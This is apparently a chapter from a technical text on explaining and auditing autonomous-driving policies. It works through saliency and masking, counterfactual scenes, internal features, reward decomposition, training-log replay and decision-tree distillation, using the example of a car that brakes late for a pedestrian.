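Gradient saliency measures how much the output would change if one input changed very slightly. For a braking command f and a pixel xᵢ, the score is |∂f/∂xᵢ|. It takes little computation, because one backward pass through the network gives the scores for every pixel. But it only measures the effect of tiny changes. If the network already detects a pedestrian with near certainty, darkening one pixel hardly affects the braking, so the pedestrian's pixels can score low even though the car is braking for that person.

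Masking instead makes a large change. The analyst covers a region of the scene, runs the policy again and records the difference. The result depends partly on what fills the region, since a black rectangle beside the road is itself an unusual object and might affect the braking. The analyst can check for this by covering an empty stretch of pavement with the same rectangle.

Masking one region at a time can also miss causes that duplicate each other. Suppose two pedestrians wait side by side, and the car would brake at 6 m/s² for either of them. Hiding one changes nothing, so both score zero. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by averaging over every combination of visible regions:

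φᵢ = Σ (over all S ⊆ N∖{i}) [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here N is the set of n regions, and v(S) is the output when only the regions in S are visible. The fraction gives equal weight to every order in which an analyst could reveal the regions. Whichever pedestrian is revealed first adds 6 m/s² of braking, and the other adds nothing, so each scores an average of 3 m/s², and the scores add up to the full 6. An exact calculation needs the output for every combination of visible regions. An image with 40 regions has over a trillion combinations, so tools such as SHAP estimate the scores from a sample.

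Many networks compute weights that set how strongly each part of the image feeds into the next stage. An attention map displays these weights, which requires no extra computation by the network. A high weight shows that the network passed on information from that part of the image, but later stages may not use it.

### Hiding the pedestrian at the crossing

Suppose an analyst masks the pedestrian in the images taken from 10 m away, and the late-braking car no longer brakes. The pedestrian therefore triggered the braking. But the analyst mainly wants to explain why the car coasted earlier, and at 30 m it coasts whether or not the pedestrian is masked. This could mean that the policy failed to detect the pedestrian, or that it detected the pedestrian but underestimated the danger.

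If the system scores its candidate manoeuvres, the analyst can learn more from the scores than from the braking command. In the earlier made-up figures, slowing gently scored −3.0 and coasting scored −2.4, a margin of 0.6 in favour of coasting. With no pedestrian, coasting would carry no expected penalty and the margin would be 3.0. If masking the pedestrian widens the margin from 0.6 to 3.0, the pedestrian influenced the policy, but not enough to make it slow the car. If the margin is 3.0 with and without the mask, the pedestrian had no influence.

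Attribution methods in general have trouble explaining what a car does not do. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) give the example of GTRS, a driving model that scores each candidate trajectory on collisions, traffic lights and other criteria. Its traffic-light score is highest when the scene contains no traffic light. A good score therefore reflects the absence of a problem, so a heat map has nothing to highlight. They suggest building models that score violations instead.

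### Filtering attention maps by their effect on steering

The practice of checking a driving network's attention map by masking parts of the image goes back to *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017). Kim and Canny trained a network to predict steering from about 16 hours of driving video from three datasets. The network assigned an attention weight to each cell of a 10 × 20 grid over the image. They then grouped the high-attention areas into blobs, blacked out each blob in turn and measured how much worse the steering prediction became.

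Most of the blobs made no real difference. Kim and Canny classed 62% of them as spurious in data from Comma.ai, a driver-assistance company, and 58% in data from a Hyundai research centre. Reading the unfiltered maps as explanations would therefore have been wrong for more than half of the highlighted areas. Adding attention did not make the steering noticeably less accurate. The average error on the Comma.ai test data was between 2.44° and 2.56°, compared with 2.54° for a similar network without attention.

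The share of spurious blobs may be too high, because Kim and Canny masked them one at a time. If the left and right lane markings each gave the network enough information to steer, masking either one would have had little effect. The experiment also covered only steering, mostly on highways in clear daylight, and left out frames in which the car had stopped, so it is weak evidence about braking for pedestrians. But researchers can treat a map as a hypothesis and test it for any driving decision.

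### Searching for a scene that changes the decision

A heat map can show that a traffic light mattered, but not that its being red mattered. Nor can masking reveal what would have made the late-braking car slow down at 30 m. A counterfactual scene can address both questions. It is a realistic image, as close as possible to the original, for which the model makes a different decision. (Other kinds of counterfactual change the reward, the simulated future or the training data.)

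Searching directly for the smallest change in the pixels doesn't work, because it tends to produce adversarial examples, in which changes too faint for a person to notice flip the output. Researchers therefore search through the images that a generative model G can produce. G turns a code z into a realistic scene, and the search looks for the code that minimises

L_decision(M(G(z)), y) + λ L_dist(z, z₀)

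M is the model under study, y is the decision the analyst wants to see, such as "stop", and z₀ is the code of the original scene. The first term shrinks as the model's output approaches y, the second keeps the new scene close to the original, and λ sets the balance between them.

In *STEEX*, Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues gave each category of object, such as cars, roads or buildings, its own part of the code and kept the layout of the scene fixed, so that an analyst can allow changes in one category only. They applied the method to a network that judges from a single image whether a car can move forward. Turning the traffic light green was enough to change the answer to "move forward", even though a stopped car still blocked the way. Red or green gleams on building fronts, which few engineers would have thought to test, could also flip the decision.

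STEEX cannot move a pedestrian or add a car. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removes this limit by representing the scene as 40 blobs, each with its own position, shape and appearance. Its L_dist adds up the changes blob by blob, which steers the search towards scenes where only a few objects differ.

They also tested whether the results help people, using a network trained to judge whether a car could turn right. The network had a deliberate flaw that let cars on the left affect its answer. Twenty participants saw its decisions together with counterfactual scenes, and twenty others saw only the decisions. On new images, the participants who had seen counterfactuals predicted the network's answer correctly 70% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the others. When asked what they had learned about the network, 65% of the counterfactual group mentioned the left side, and nobody in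 the other group did. This is good evidence that counterfactuals can expose a flaw, though about a third of the people who saw them still missed it.

For the late-braking car, a search starting from the image at 30 m might return a scene in which the pedestrian is in mid-stride, which would suggest that the policy relies on movement. But both tools edit single images, and a policy that detects movement by comparing frames would need a consistent edit to a whole sequence. An assessor should also check whether the change ought to affect the decision, because the existence of a counterfactual is not in itself a sign of a flaw. STEEX found a counterfactual more than 99.5% of the time for every network that Jacob and colleagues tested.

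### Maps that look right and are wrong

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from a popular variant, guided backpropagation, barely did. They still traced the outlines of objects, much as an edge detector would. A map like this could highlight the pedestrian at the crossing regardless of what the policy had learned.

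The test works better for rejecting methods than for ranking them. Binder, Weber and colleagues showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023) that uninformative maps can pass it easily. They also found that strong signals from the lower layers often survive when only the layers above are randomized, so even a faithful map may still look partly the same. They recommend against choosing a method on this test alone, and compare it with tests of how the output responds when the highlighted pixels change.

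In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) examined the conclusions that people draw from saliency maps of RL agents, using versions of Atari games that they could alter. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. Saliency maps had highlighted a tunnel through the wall, and researchers had inferred that the agent had learned to aim for tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall, the highlighting did not move with the tunnel, as it should have if the agent were aiming for tunnels. In Amidar, changing the displayed score harmed the agent's play to different degrees, yet the maps stayed similar. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but do not confirm them.

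Their evidence comes from a few games and older saliency methods. Huber, Limmer and André (2022) later compared newer masking methods on Atari agents, using weight randomisation and testing whether the highlighted pixels were enough to restore the agent's decision. Testing a method on the agent in question is better than assuming that results from image classifiers carry over.

A faithful map can also reveal that the policy relies on the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns from recordings in which a brake indicator on the dashboard is visible. The light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict braking from the light and ignore a pedestrian. It predicts very well on recordings, but on the road the light stays off until the network brakes, so it gets no signal to start braking.

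In experiments, they produced the same effect by letting an imitating agent observe the previous action, which made it play worse. Their remedy was to train one policy that could work with different subsets of its inputs, then choose a subset by consulting an expert or trying them out. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the diagnosis and attribute the failure to a change in the data, since the policy's own actions determine what it observes next. They argue that the remedy should address this feedback. Under either explanation, accuracy on recordings is poor evidence that the policy will drive well.

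The late-braking car might therefore have coasted at each step partly because it had been coasting at the step before. An analyst could test this by keeping the images the same and changing the record of the car's recent motion. A heat map over the camera image wouldn't show this, because the car's own motion isn't in the image.

### Masking tests on recent driving models

Current planners are harder to study than image classifiers because they take in several camera views and produce a whole trajectory. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts masking to three planners that each use six cameras. The method looks for image regions where keeping only those regions barely changes the planned trajectory, but removing them changes it a lot.

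They measured faithfulness in a similar way. An insertion test reveals the regions in order of importance and scores how quickly the original trajectory returns, so a higher score is better. A deletion test removes the regions in the same order and scores how much of the original trajectory remains, so a lower score is better. The table gives the results for UniAD, one of the three planners.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Minutes per decision |
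|---|---|---|---|
| RISE (random masks) | 0.735 | 0.340 | 26 |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.776 | 0.154 | 21 |
| EAGLE (slower, more thorough search) | 0.876 | 0.153 | 106 |

These scores are evidence that the highlighted regions affect the planner's output, but they favour methods that choose regions by masking, because the test masks the same regions in the same way. A planner may also respond differently to a mostly blank image than to a real street. Twenty minutes per decision is acceptable when investigating a crash but far too slow for monitoring a moving car.

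Yang and colleagues also measured how far each map concentrated on a few regions or cameras, and used this to predict whether the planned trajectory would hit something in the recorded scene. The predictions ranked a colliding plan as riskier than a safe one about 77% of the time, compared with 55% to 64% for predictions based on the number and layout of objects. An assessor could use them to decide which scenes to examine first, but they don't identify the cause of a bad plan.

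### Features inside the network

Other researchers look for features that people can interpret inside a driving network. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the driving network's internal signals x as Dz. The columns of D are the features, which stay the same for every scene, and z lists their strengths, nearly all zero for any one scene. Researchers fit the autoencoder to a finished policy, whereas designers build concepts into some other models from the start. An analyst looks at the scenes in which a feature is strongest and gives it a name, such as "car ahead". The name is only a guess until someone changes the feature's strength and observes what the policy does.

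To find what GTRS responded to, Motzkus and Bernhard set features to their average strength and recorded how each of the model's scores changed. A feature for a car close ahead affected the traffic-light score. They attribute this to the training data, in which a car close ahead often coincides with a junction or a red light. Such a model might judge a red light less reliably when no other car is waiting at it, though they did not test that case.

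They then switched off three features that seemed harmful. The overall driving score on a standard benchmark rose from 0.496 to 0.593, and the score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 0.918 to 0.972. But the score for progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so part of the gain may come from more cautious driving. Inserting the autoencoder had already lowered the overall score from 0.524 to 0.496, so they were analysing a slightly different policy from the original.

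A stricter test compares two measurements of the same feature. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, edited camera images to add a pedestrian, add a stop sign or turn a green light red, and recorded which features responded. They then strengthened each of these features and measured the change in braking. If the policy uses a feature to decide when to brake, the two measurements should agree. They agreed in direction 61% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance, and their correlation was 0.172, so one measurement accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that some features that respond to an edit do not have a clear effect on braking.

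The image accounted for about 33% of the variation in the features, including its interactions with other inputs. The route instruction and the car's own recent motion accounted for the remaining 67%. A planner needs both of these inputs, so their large share does not prove causal confusion, but it is a reason to test the effect of past motion as well as the image.

In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that combine planning with predicting how the scene will develop. They matched features to labelled cars, roads and traffic lights, but cautioned that a good match does not show that a feature affects the driving. In two simulated scenes, changing one group of features prevented a collision. However, they chose the scenes and the edits after an exploratory search, and the edits were about 10 and 2.5 times as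 large as the original signal. Edits that large might change the trajectory even if the features normally have little influence on it.

### Which questions an assessor can answer

The most dependable evidence comes from re-running a scene with one thing changed, as in the safety case for the crossing. This can show whether the pedestrian affected a particular decision. Repeating the same change in many scenes shows how widely that dependence holds within the ODD, though only for the kinds of scene tested.

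Heat maps, counterfactual searches and internal features are better suited to finding what to test next. Without them, an assessor might never think to test reflections on buildings or the car's own brake indicator, but the assessor still has to confirm each suggestion with a re-run.

Even a well-confirmed result shows only which parts of the input the policy responded to. The developer still has to find out what in the training made it respond that way.

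## Explaining a choice by rewards, causes and training experience

A policy trained by RL chooses whether to coast or brake according to the consequences that training has associated with each action. An explanation of that choice can describe the rewards and events that were likely to follow, or the training experience that led the policy to choose one action over the other.

### Splitting a value into its rewards

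An action value Q(s, a) is a single number, so it hides the trade-off behind it. Designers usually build the reward from several parts, such as progress, collisions and comfort. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed keeping the parts separate throughout training. The system learns one value for each part c, and these add up to the ordinary value:

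Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

After each step, training moves every part towards a target, the reward of that kind just received plus the discounted value of what follows:

target for Q_c(s, a) = r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)

Here s′ is the next state and a⁺ is the action the car would take in that state, which is the one with the highest total value. An earlier method calculated each part using the next action that was best for that part alone. At the crossing, the progress part would then be calculated as if the car drove on next, and the collision part as if it stopped. Coasting would look good on both parts, although the car cannot both drive on and stop.

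Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this error in a small grid world. An agent directly below a treasure kept walking into a wall, because one part of its value included gold that the agent never went to fetch. They proved that their own update reaches the correct values when the system stores them in a table. They have no such proof for neural networks, but their network came very close to the true values in the grid world, where they could calculate them.

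### Progress against collision risk at 20 m

Suppose the late-braking car is 20 m from the line and would need to brake at 3.6 m/s² to stop there. Its system holds these values, which are invented for this example.

| | Progress | Collision | Comfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 9 | −3 | 0 | 6 |
| Brake | 5 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Coast minus brake | +4 | −2 | +2 | +4 |

Coasting is worse than braking only on collisions, by 2 points. Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation, which lists the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Progress is enough by itself because its advantage is 4 points, while the comfort advantage only equals the disadvantage. The explanation then adds the fewest disadvantages needed to show that every listed advantage was necessary, in this case the collision risk. So the car coasted because the expected gain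 in progress outweighed the extra risk of a collision.

With three parts, this saves little effort compared with reading the table. It helps more when the reward has many parts, such as the eight in Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft simulation that Juozapaitis and colleagues also studied. Near the landing pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the agent's choices depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, which designers add to speed up learning. Here they rewarded low speed and closeness to the pad. A driving policy could go wrong in the same way if its designers added a small reward for keeping up with traffic.

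The breakdown can also reveal an error in the values. Coasting has a comfort value of 0, but the car braked at 6 m/s² less than a second later. If coasting towards pedestrians often ends in hard braking, its comfort value should be well below 0.

The table cannot show whether the system failed to detect the pedestrian or undervalued the danger. Ignoring discounting, a collision value of −3 could reflect an estimated 3% chance of a 100-point penalty. If the true chance is 10%, that estimate is too low. The value could also reflect a correct estimate of 10% with a penalty of only 30 points, which is too small. Or the system may not have detected anyone, but has learned to attach a small risk to every crossing with a parked van. To find out, a developer has to look up the penalty in the reward code and check whether masking the pedestrian changes the collision values.

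Reward bars are also hard for non-experts to use unaided. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* describes an experiment in which 124 non-experts watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Only those who saw both reward bars and saliency maps understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither.

### When the parts are not what their names suggest

The teacher policy in *DriveZero* has a critic with eight values. One covers serious events such as collisions, one covers reaching the goal, and six cover driving quality, including comfort and time-to-collision. The eight add up exactly to the total, but the six quality values all come from one reward. That reward is the product of six scores between 0 and 1, and the developers divide it among the six values in proportion to how far each score falls short of 1.

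If time-to-collision scores 0.5, comfort scores 0.9 and the other four are perfect, the product is 0.45. Time-to-collision receives five-sixths of that product, comfort one-sixth and the others nothing. A large share for time-to-collision can therefore mean that the car was too close to something, though most readers would assume the opposite.

A breakdown also leaves out anything the reward omits. The DriveZero teacher's reward has no term for running a red light, so none of the eight values can show that the policy gave red lights too little weight.

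An explanation based on values also depends on whether those values took part in the decision. DriveZero's camera-based policy has no critic, so values play no part in its decisions. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving (2025)* describes a system that chooses among proposed manoeuvres using four learned values, for following the route, distance from the lane, collisions and speed. These values faithfully explain why the system chose one proposal over another, but not why it proposed those manoeuvres.

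Developers who have only a single reward can split it into components afterwards. *TalkToAgent* (2025) has a language model rewrite the reward code as named components. The developer should check that these add up to the original reward. The developer should then run the policy many times from the same state, coasting first in half the runs and braking first in the other half, and total each component separately for the two actions. This measures what follows from each action under that policy, which may differ from the critic's estimates.

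### Simulating what else could have happened

Reward values give little information about which events on the road prompted a manoeuvre. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a method for finding these events. CEMA goes back to a moment before the manoeuvre and simulates 100 ways traffic might have developed from there. The car makes the same manoeuvre in only some of these simulations.

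CEMA then ranks two kinds of cause. To rank causes related to the car's purpose, it compares the average rewards in futures with and without the manoeuvre. To rank outside causes, it fits a simple statistical model (logistic regression) that predicts the manoeuvre from what other vehicles did, such as slowing down or turning. The behaviour that best predicts the manoeuvre ranks highest.

In one of the four test scenarios, another car cuts in front of the automated car and slows to turn right, and the automated car changes lanes. CEMA's explanation was that changing lanes reduced the time to the goal, because the other car was slower and decelerating to turn. The other three scenarios cover a junction, a roundabout and a merge into a queue where another driver leaves a gap. In all four, the causes CEMA identified agreed with explanations that experts had already written. Gyevnar and colleagues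 also raised the number of vehicles in the first scenario to 20, and CEMA still found the main causes among 180 features.

They then asked 54 people to explain the scenarios in their own words, and 200 others to rate the best of these explanations alongside CEMA's. Participants rated CEMA's at least as highly as the human ones. Those who saw explanations before being asked about trust reported slightly more trust, but it remained low overall. Participants could not check whether the explanations were true, so the ratings show only that people found them good.

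CEMA has not yet been tested on the hardest case, a deep RL policy. It has been used to explain IGP2, a planner that already searches through possible manoeuvres and scores them. The method could also work with a deep RL policy, as long as a simulator can run the policy and produce realistic behaviour from other road users.

At the crossing, a developer could simulate 100 futures from the 30 m point. Suppose the pedestrian starts walking early in 20 of them, and the car slows in good time in 19 of those but in only 1 of the other 80. Walking would then rank as the main cause. But the result depends on what the simulator includes. If the simulation starts from the car's list of detected objects and the pedestrian is not on it, the pedestrian will be missing from all 100 futures. The ranking is also based on correlation, so if people in the simulator always turn their heads before they walk,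 the method cannot separate the effects of the two. The developer would have to change one and hold the other fixed.

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system, AXIS, in which a language model chooses which changes to simulate. The model can query a driving simulator about what would happen if, say, a vehicle were absent or turned at a given moment. Across 10 scenarios, this raised the rated correctness of explanations by 8% to 18% for all five language models tested. However, another language model rated the explanations, and the published AXIS scores come from the round of questioning that produced the highest-rated explanation. The models without a simulator had only one attempt, so the comparison favours AXIS.

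### Finding a nearby situation with a different choice

Another way to explain why the car coasted is to find a similar situation in which it would have braked. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) released EARL, a software library of four methods for finding such situations. One generates a new state directly, much as scenes are generated for image-based models. The other three search for states that the agent could actually reach, preferring those that take few steps, fit the policy's usual behaviour and do not depend on chance.

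Of these methods, one looks for a future in which the agent would choose differently, and another looks for a change to the past that would have led it to choose differently. For the late-braking car, the second method might show that the car would have braked at 24 m if it had approached at 9 m/s instead of 12 m/s. That would suggest a fault that depends on speed, which an analyst who only edited the camera image would miss.

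Gajcin and colleagues tested the library on a simulated bike-sharing scheme with five stations, not on driving. After many hours of training, the generator produced each state in under a millisecond, but 18% of the states it produced were impossible, for example with more bikes at a station than it could hold. The search methods produced only possible states and needed no training, but took between 35 seconds and about 3 minutes to find each one, which is fast enough for an investigator. The researchers did not test whether the explanations help people.

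The test used 100 states in which the best action was worth much more than the worst. This way of choosing states comes from HIGHLIGHTS, which summarises a policy by showing people a few important moments instead of hours of routine behaviour. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* notes that such summaries can also help people compare policies.

For safety work, the weakness of HIGHLIGHTS is that it measures importance by the policy's own value estimates. If the system underestimates the danger at a crossing, it will rate coasting and braking almost equally, and the summary will probably leave that crossing out. An assessor would do better to select moments by an outside measure, such as time-to-collision, or by where two versions of the policy would act differently.

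### Replaying the training log

None of these methods shows where the values came from. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) traces them to individual training events in an unusually simple driving agent, which stores its action values in a lookup table instead of a neural network. The agent drives in one town in the CARLA simulator and chooses among nine combinations of steering and pedals five times a second. It represents its situation with seven features, each divided into a few bands: its speed, steering, position in the lane and direction relative to the route, and the type of any object, its distance and whether it is in the way.

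The agent learned by Q-learning, which changes one entry in the table after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The step size α sets how far the entry moves, and the max is over the actions a′ available in the next state. When an episode ends, the term for the next state drops out. Irfan and colleagues logged every update, so they could replay the updates from the original table and obtain exactly the same agent. They could also change some updates and see what agent would have resulted.

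They defined a "bad experience" as an update that involved a safety or task event. These events ranged from collisions and leaving the road, which ended the episode, to minor hazards such as failing to yield to a pedestrian. They then compared three versions of the agent. FULL keeps all updates. SKIP leaves out the bad experiences. NEUTRALIZE keeps them but removes their penalties, so leaving the road still ends the episode but carries no extra penalty.

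Training had six stages, each starting from the table the previous stage produced. The changes made for a stage affected only that stage. The results table shows how many of 40 test runs reached the goal.

| Stage | FULL | SKIP | NEUTRALIZE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop with four junctions | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
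| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

On the full task, which combines the loop with the parked vehicle and the pedestrian, the agent could not reach the goal if either its bad experiences or just their penalties were removed. On three of the simpler stages, removing either made almost no difference. In the loop and pedestrian stages, removing only the penalties did more harm than removing the experiences. An agent that keeps the experience of cutting across a kerb but not the penalty learns only that the manoeuvre made progress.

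The full-task result may overstate the importance of bad experiences. They made up 22% of the updates in that stage, so some of the damage could come simply from losing so much training. Irfan and colleagues did not test the effect of removing the same number of ordinary updates.

### Which experience changed the decision

To explain single decisions, Irfan and colleagues looked at runs in which FULL reached the goal and SKIP or NEUTRALIZE failed. In the two seconds before each failure, they found the latest moment at which FULL would have acted differently. This gave 47 distinct decisions. For each, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that made FULL change its choice when they were removed or had their penalties removed. In 46 of the 47, FULL switched to the action that the failing agent had taken. In 25 cases, a single experience was enough to change the choice.

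In one decision, FULL chose to brake while steering left rather than accelerate straight on. In training episode 435, the agent had accelerated straight on in the same situation and left the road. The single update from that experience lowered the value of accelerating straight on from 41.65 to 32.53.

| Treatment of the episode 435 update | Lead of "left and brake" over "straight and accelerate" |
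|---|---|
| Kept | 6.14 |
| Kept without its penalty | 0.48 |
| Removed | −1.49 |

The penalty accounts for 5.66 points of the total shift of 7.63. The remaining 1.97 comes from the rest of the experience, including the episode ending there. This explanation is more specific than a reward breakdown can be, because it identifies the event as well as the kind of reward.

Irfan and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, removing the same number of other bad experiences, chosen at random, never changed the decision. This is weak evidence, since most entries in a lookup table have no connection with the decision. The second, stricter control removed ordinary experiences of the rejected action in the same situation. This changed the decision in 6 of the 26 cases that had such experiences, so the bad experiences were not always the only explanation.

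They also tested whether the decisions mattered for the driving. In nine valid runs, a failing agent drove up to the explained decision and FULL then took over. FULL reached the goal in three of these runs, but when it took over without the explaining experiences, it failed in all nine. The experiences clearly made the difference in those three runs. In the other six, the handover came too late for FULL to recover. Nine runs give little evidence of how often the experiences would make a difference elsewhere.

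Many of the agent's choices were also close. On the full task, the median gap between its two best actions was 0.009 points, so a small change to the log could easily change a decision. Five of the 47 explained actions had never received an update, and four were exact ties that the software settled by a fixed order. FULL passed through the explained situation in only 38 of the 140 underlying cases, so most explanations concern situations that the trained agent rarely enters by itself. Irfan and colleagues trained each stage only once, so another training run might have produced different explanations.

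Removing experiences can only reveal the influence of experiences the agent had, which would be the main difficulty with the late-braking car. If no standing pedestrian ever stepped out during training, the log contains no such event to remove. The developer would have to add one and replay the log to see whether the car then brakes.

### Replay is not retraining

Replay holds all later training data fixed, but a real learner that missed one experience would have behaved differently afterwards and collected different data. If a developer deletes the only collision at a particular junction, the agent trained by replay never learns to slow down there. In a real training run, the agent would probably keep driving too fast there until it crashed, and end up with much the same policy as the original agent.

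Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, proved that better calculation cannot, in general, close this gap. Even complete knowledge of how the learner would respond to every possible fixed log is not enough to work out what would have happened if it had gone on collecting its own data. Rege also gives an example in which an experience appears to help under replay but does harm when the learner collects its own data. An exception is a simple setting in which the learner affects its future data only through choices whose probabilities are known. Driving does not fit this setting, because each manoeuvre changes the situations that come next.

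Irfan and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe edits to a fixed log and do not account for changes in the agent's exploration or in the interventions of the rule-based teacher that helped train it. Their replay shows exactly how this agent's table got its values, but it cannot show that the agent would have driven off the road without episode 435.

### From a lookup table to a deep network

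In a table, an update changes one entry, and other entries change only when later updates use that entry. In a neural network, every update shifts weights that all situations share, so an episode at a roundabout can slightly change how the car brakes at a crossing. Exact replay is possible in principle if the developer has saved the starting weights, all the data and their order, and if the hardware repeats its arithmetic exactly. But there would be far more to replay. The published settings for DriveZero's teacher imply about 52 billion simulated steps, roughly 150,000 times the number of updates in the full-task log.

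Researchers estimate the influence of an experience instead of rerunning the training. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) starts with the small change that one training sample made to the weights, then calculates how each later update would have enlarged or shrunk it. The method can also include the sample's effect on which data the agent collects next.

Liu and colleagues compared the estimates with real retraining on two simulated walking robots, removing groups of samples and letting the agent collect new data. The correlation between the estimated and actual effects was about 0.19 for one robot and 0.22 for the other, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A simpler method scored 0.06 and 0.14. Random variation between training runs may explain part of the shortfall. Using the approach to filter out unhelpful data improved training, but the estimates are much too rough for anyone to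 blame a crash on a particular episode.

Including the change in later data made almost no difference to these scores. This does not contradict Rege, because the test covered only two consecutive rounds of training, and a small effect per round could build up over thousands. In another task, Liu and colleagues found that some samples that looked harmful over one round were beneficial over many.

A result like that of Irfan and colleagues would hold for a deep driving policy only if the estimates predicted the outcome of retraining far better than they do now. The effect of the suspected experiences would also have to be distinguishable from the differences between training runs that vary only in their random numbers. This is more likely for a whole group of experiences, such as every scene with a parked van, than for a single episode. Removing random experiences as a control would become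 much more informative, because any experience could in principle affect any of a network's decisions.

### Correcting the fault and checking the correction

Suppose the developer finds that the late-braking car's system estimated the chance of a collision at 3% when it was really 10%. With the values from the 20 m example, and nothing else changed, more than tripling the collision penalty would make braking the better choice. But it would also more than triple the weight of every collision estimate that was already right, and the car would start slowing for people who pose no risk. Correcting the estimate instead would lower the value of coasting from 6 to −1 and of braking from 2 to about −0.3, so the car would brake here and drive as before elsewhere.

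Both corrections pass a rerun of the original scene. To tell them apart, the developer can compare the collision values before and after each correction in scenes where those values were already right, such as one with a person walking away from the road. If those values have also tripled, the correction was too broad.

Adding a reward term to correct one behaviour can lower a policy's performance on other measures. When the DriveZero team added a red-light term to a version of the teacher, red-light violations fell from 3.88% to 2.03% of the relevant scenes, but all six benchmark scores also fell, by between 1.2 and 3.1 points. The benchmark does not count red-light violations, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the new term made the policy worse.

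To check whether the cause has gone, the developer can run the old and new policies in simulation from the same 100 starting points and compare how they respond to a standing pedestrian and to a van alone. The simulator has to be able to produce the event being tested. In DriveZero's training, pedestrians repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, so a developer using a similar simulator would have to edit the recordings to make a standing person step out.

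An improvement after retraining might not come from the newly added scenes. The developer can test this by training three versions with the added scenes and three with the same number of extra ordinary scenes, each from a different random seed. If the added scenes made no difference, and three of the six versions braked in time, the chance that those three would be exactly the ones trained with the added scenes is one in twenty. DriveZero's teacher took about 21 hours to train on 96 graphics processors, so six such runs, one after another, would take a little over five days.

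## Driving policies designed to be readable

If the developer of the late-braking car could read its policy, they might not need to mask images or replay training logs to find the condition that makes it coast towards a standing pedestrian. Researchers have tried to make driving policies readable by replacing a neural policy with a decision tree, by having the network draw a map of what it has detected, and by making it base its decisions on named concepts. Each design helps an assessor only to the extent that the readable part controls the car.

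### Turning a neural policy into a decision tree

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its inputs, such as whether the person is less than 24 m away, and each path ends in an action. Trees are hard to train by trial and error, so researchers often train a neural network first and then fit a tree that copies it. This is called policy distillation, with the network as teacher and the tree as student.

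Fitting the tree to recordings of the teacher has the same defect as imitating human drivers, because the tree's small errors lead to situations that the recordings don't contain. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, avoids this by letting the tree drive during training:

1. The teacher drives, and the developer records each state together with the teacher's action.
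2. The developer gives each recorded state s the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a).
3. The developer draws a training set from the records, picking states in proportion to their weights, and fits a tree to it.
4. The tree drives. The developer records the states it reaches, labels each with the action the teacher would have taken there, and adds them to the records.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times (80 rounds for the video game Pong), the developer keeps the tree that did best in validation.

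V(s) is the value of the teacher's choice, and min Q(s, a) is the value of the worst available action, so the weight is the most reward a wrong choice could lose. If the tree chooses action a, the actual loss is V(s) − Q(s, a). Bastani and colleagues proved that these losses, added up over the states the tree visits, equal the total reward the tree loses compared with the teacher. An older method, DAGGER, weights all mistakes equally, so it uses much of the tree on states where the choice hardly matters.

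The weights come from the teacher's own estimates, so they can be too low where the teacher underestimates danger. In the earlier made-up figures for the crossing, slowing gently from 30 m had an estimated value of −3.0 and coasting had −2.4, so VIPER would give that state a weight of 0.6. With the better discount factor, coasting would have scored −7.5 and the weight would have been 4.5. The tree is therefore most likely to copy the teacher poorly in states like this one, where an investigator most needs an accurate copy.

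### What a developer can prove about a tree

A tree divides the possible inputs into regions and applies a simple rule in each, so a developer can write "the policy never does X" as a set of inequalities and have a program search for an exception. Bastani and colleagues did this for a toy version of Pong, in which a paddle has to keep a bouncing ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes (questions and final actions together) that scored perfectly in 50 test games. The search still found that the tree can lose when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. Adding one question at the top of the tree or slightly lengthening the paddle fixed this, and in both cases the program proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

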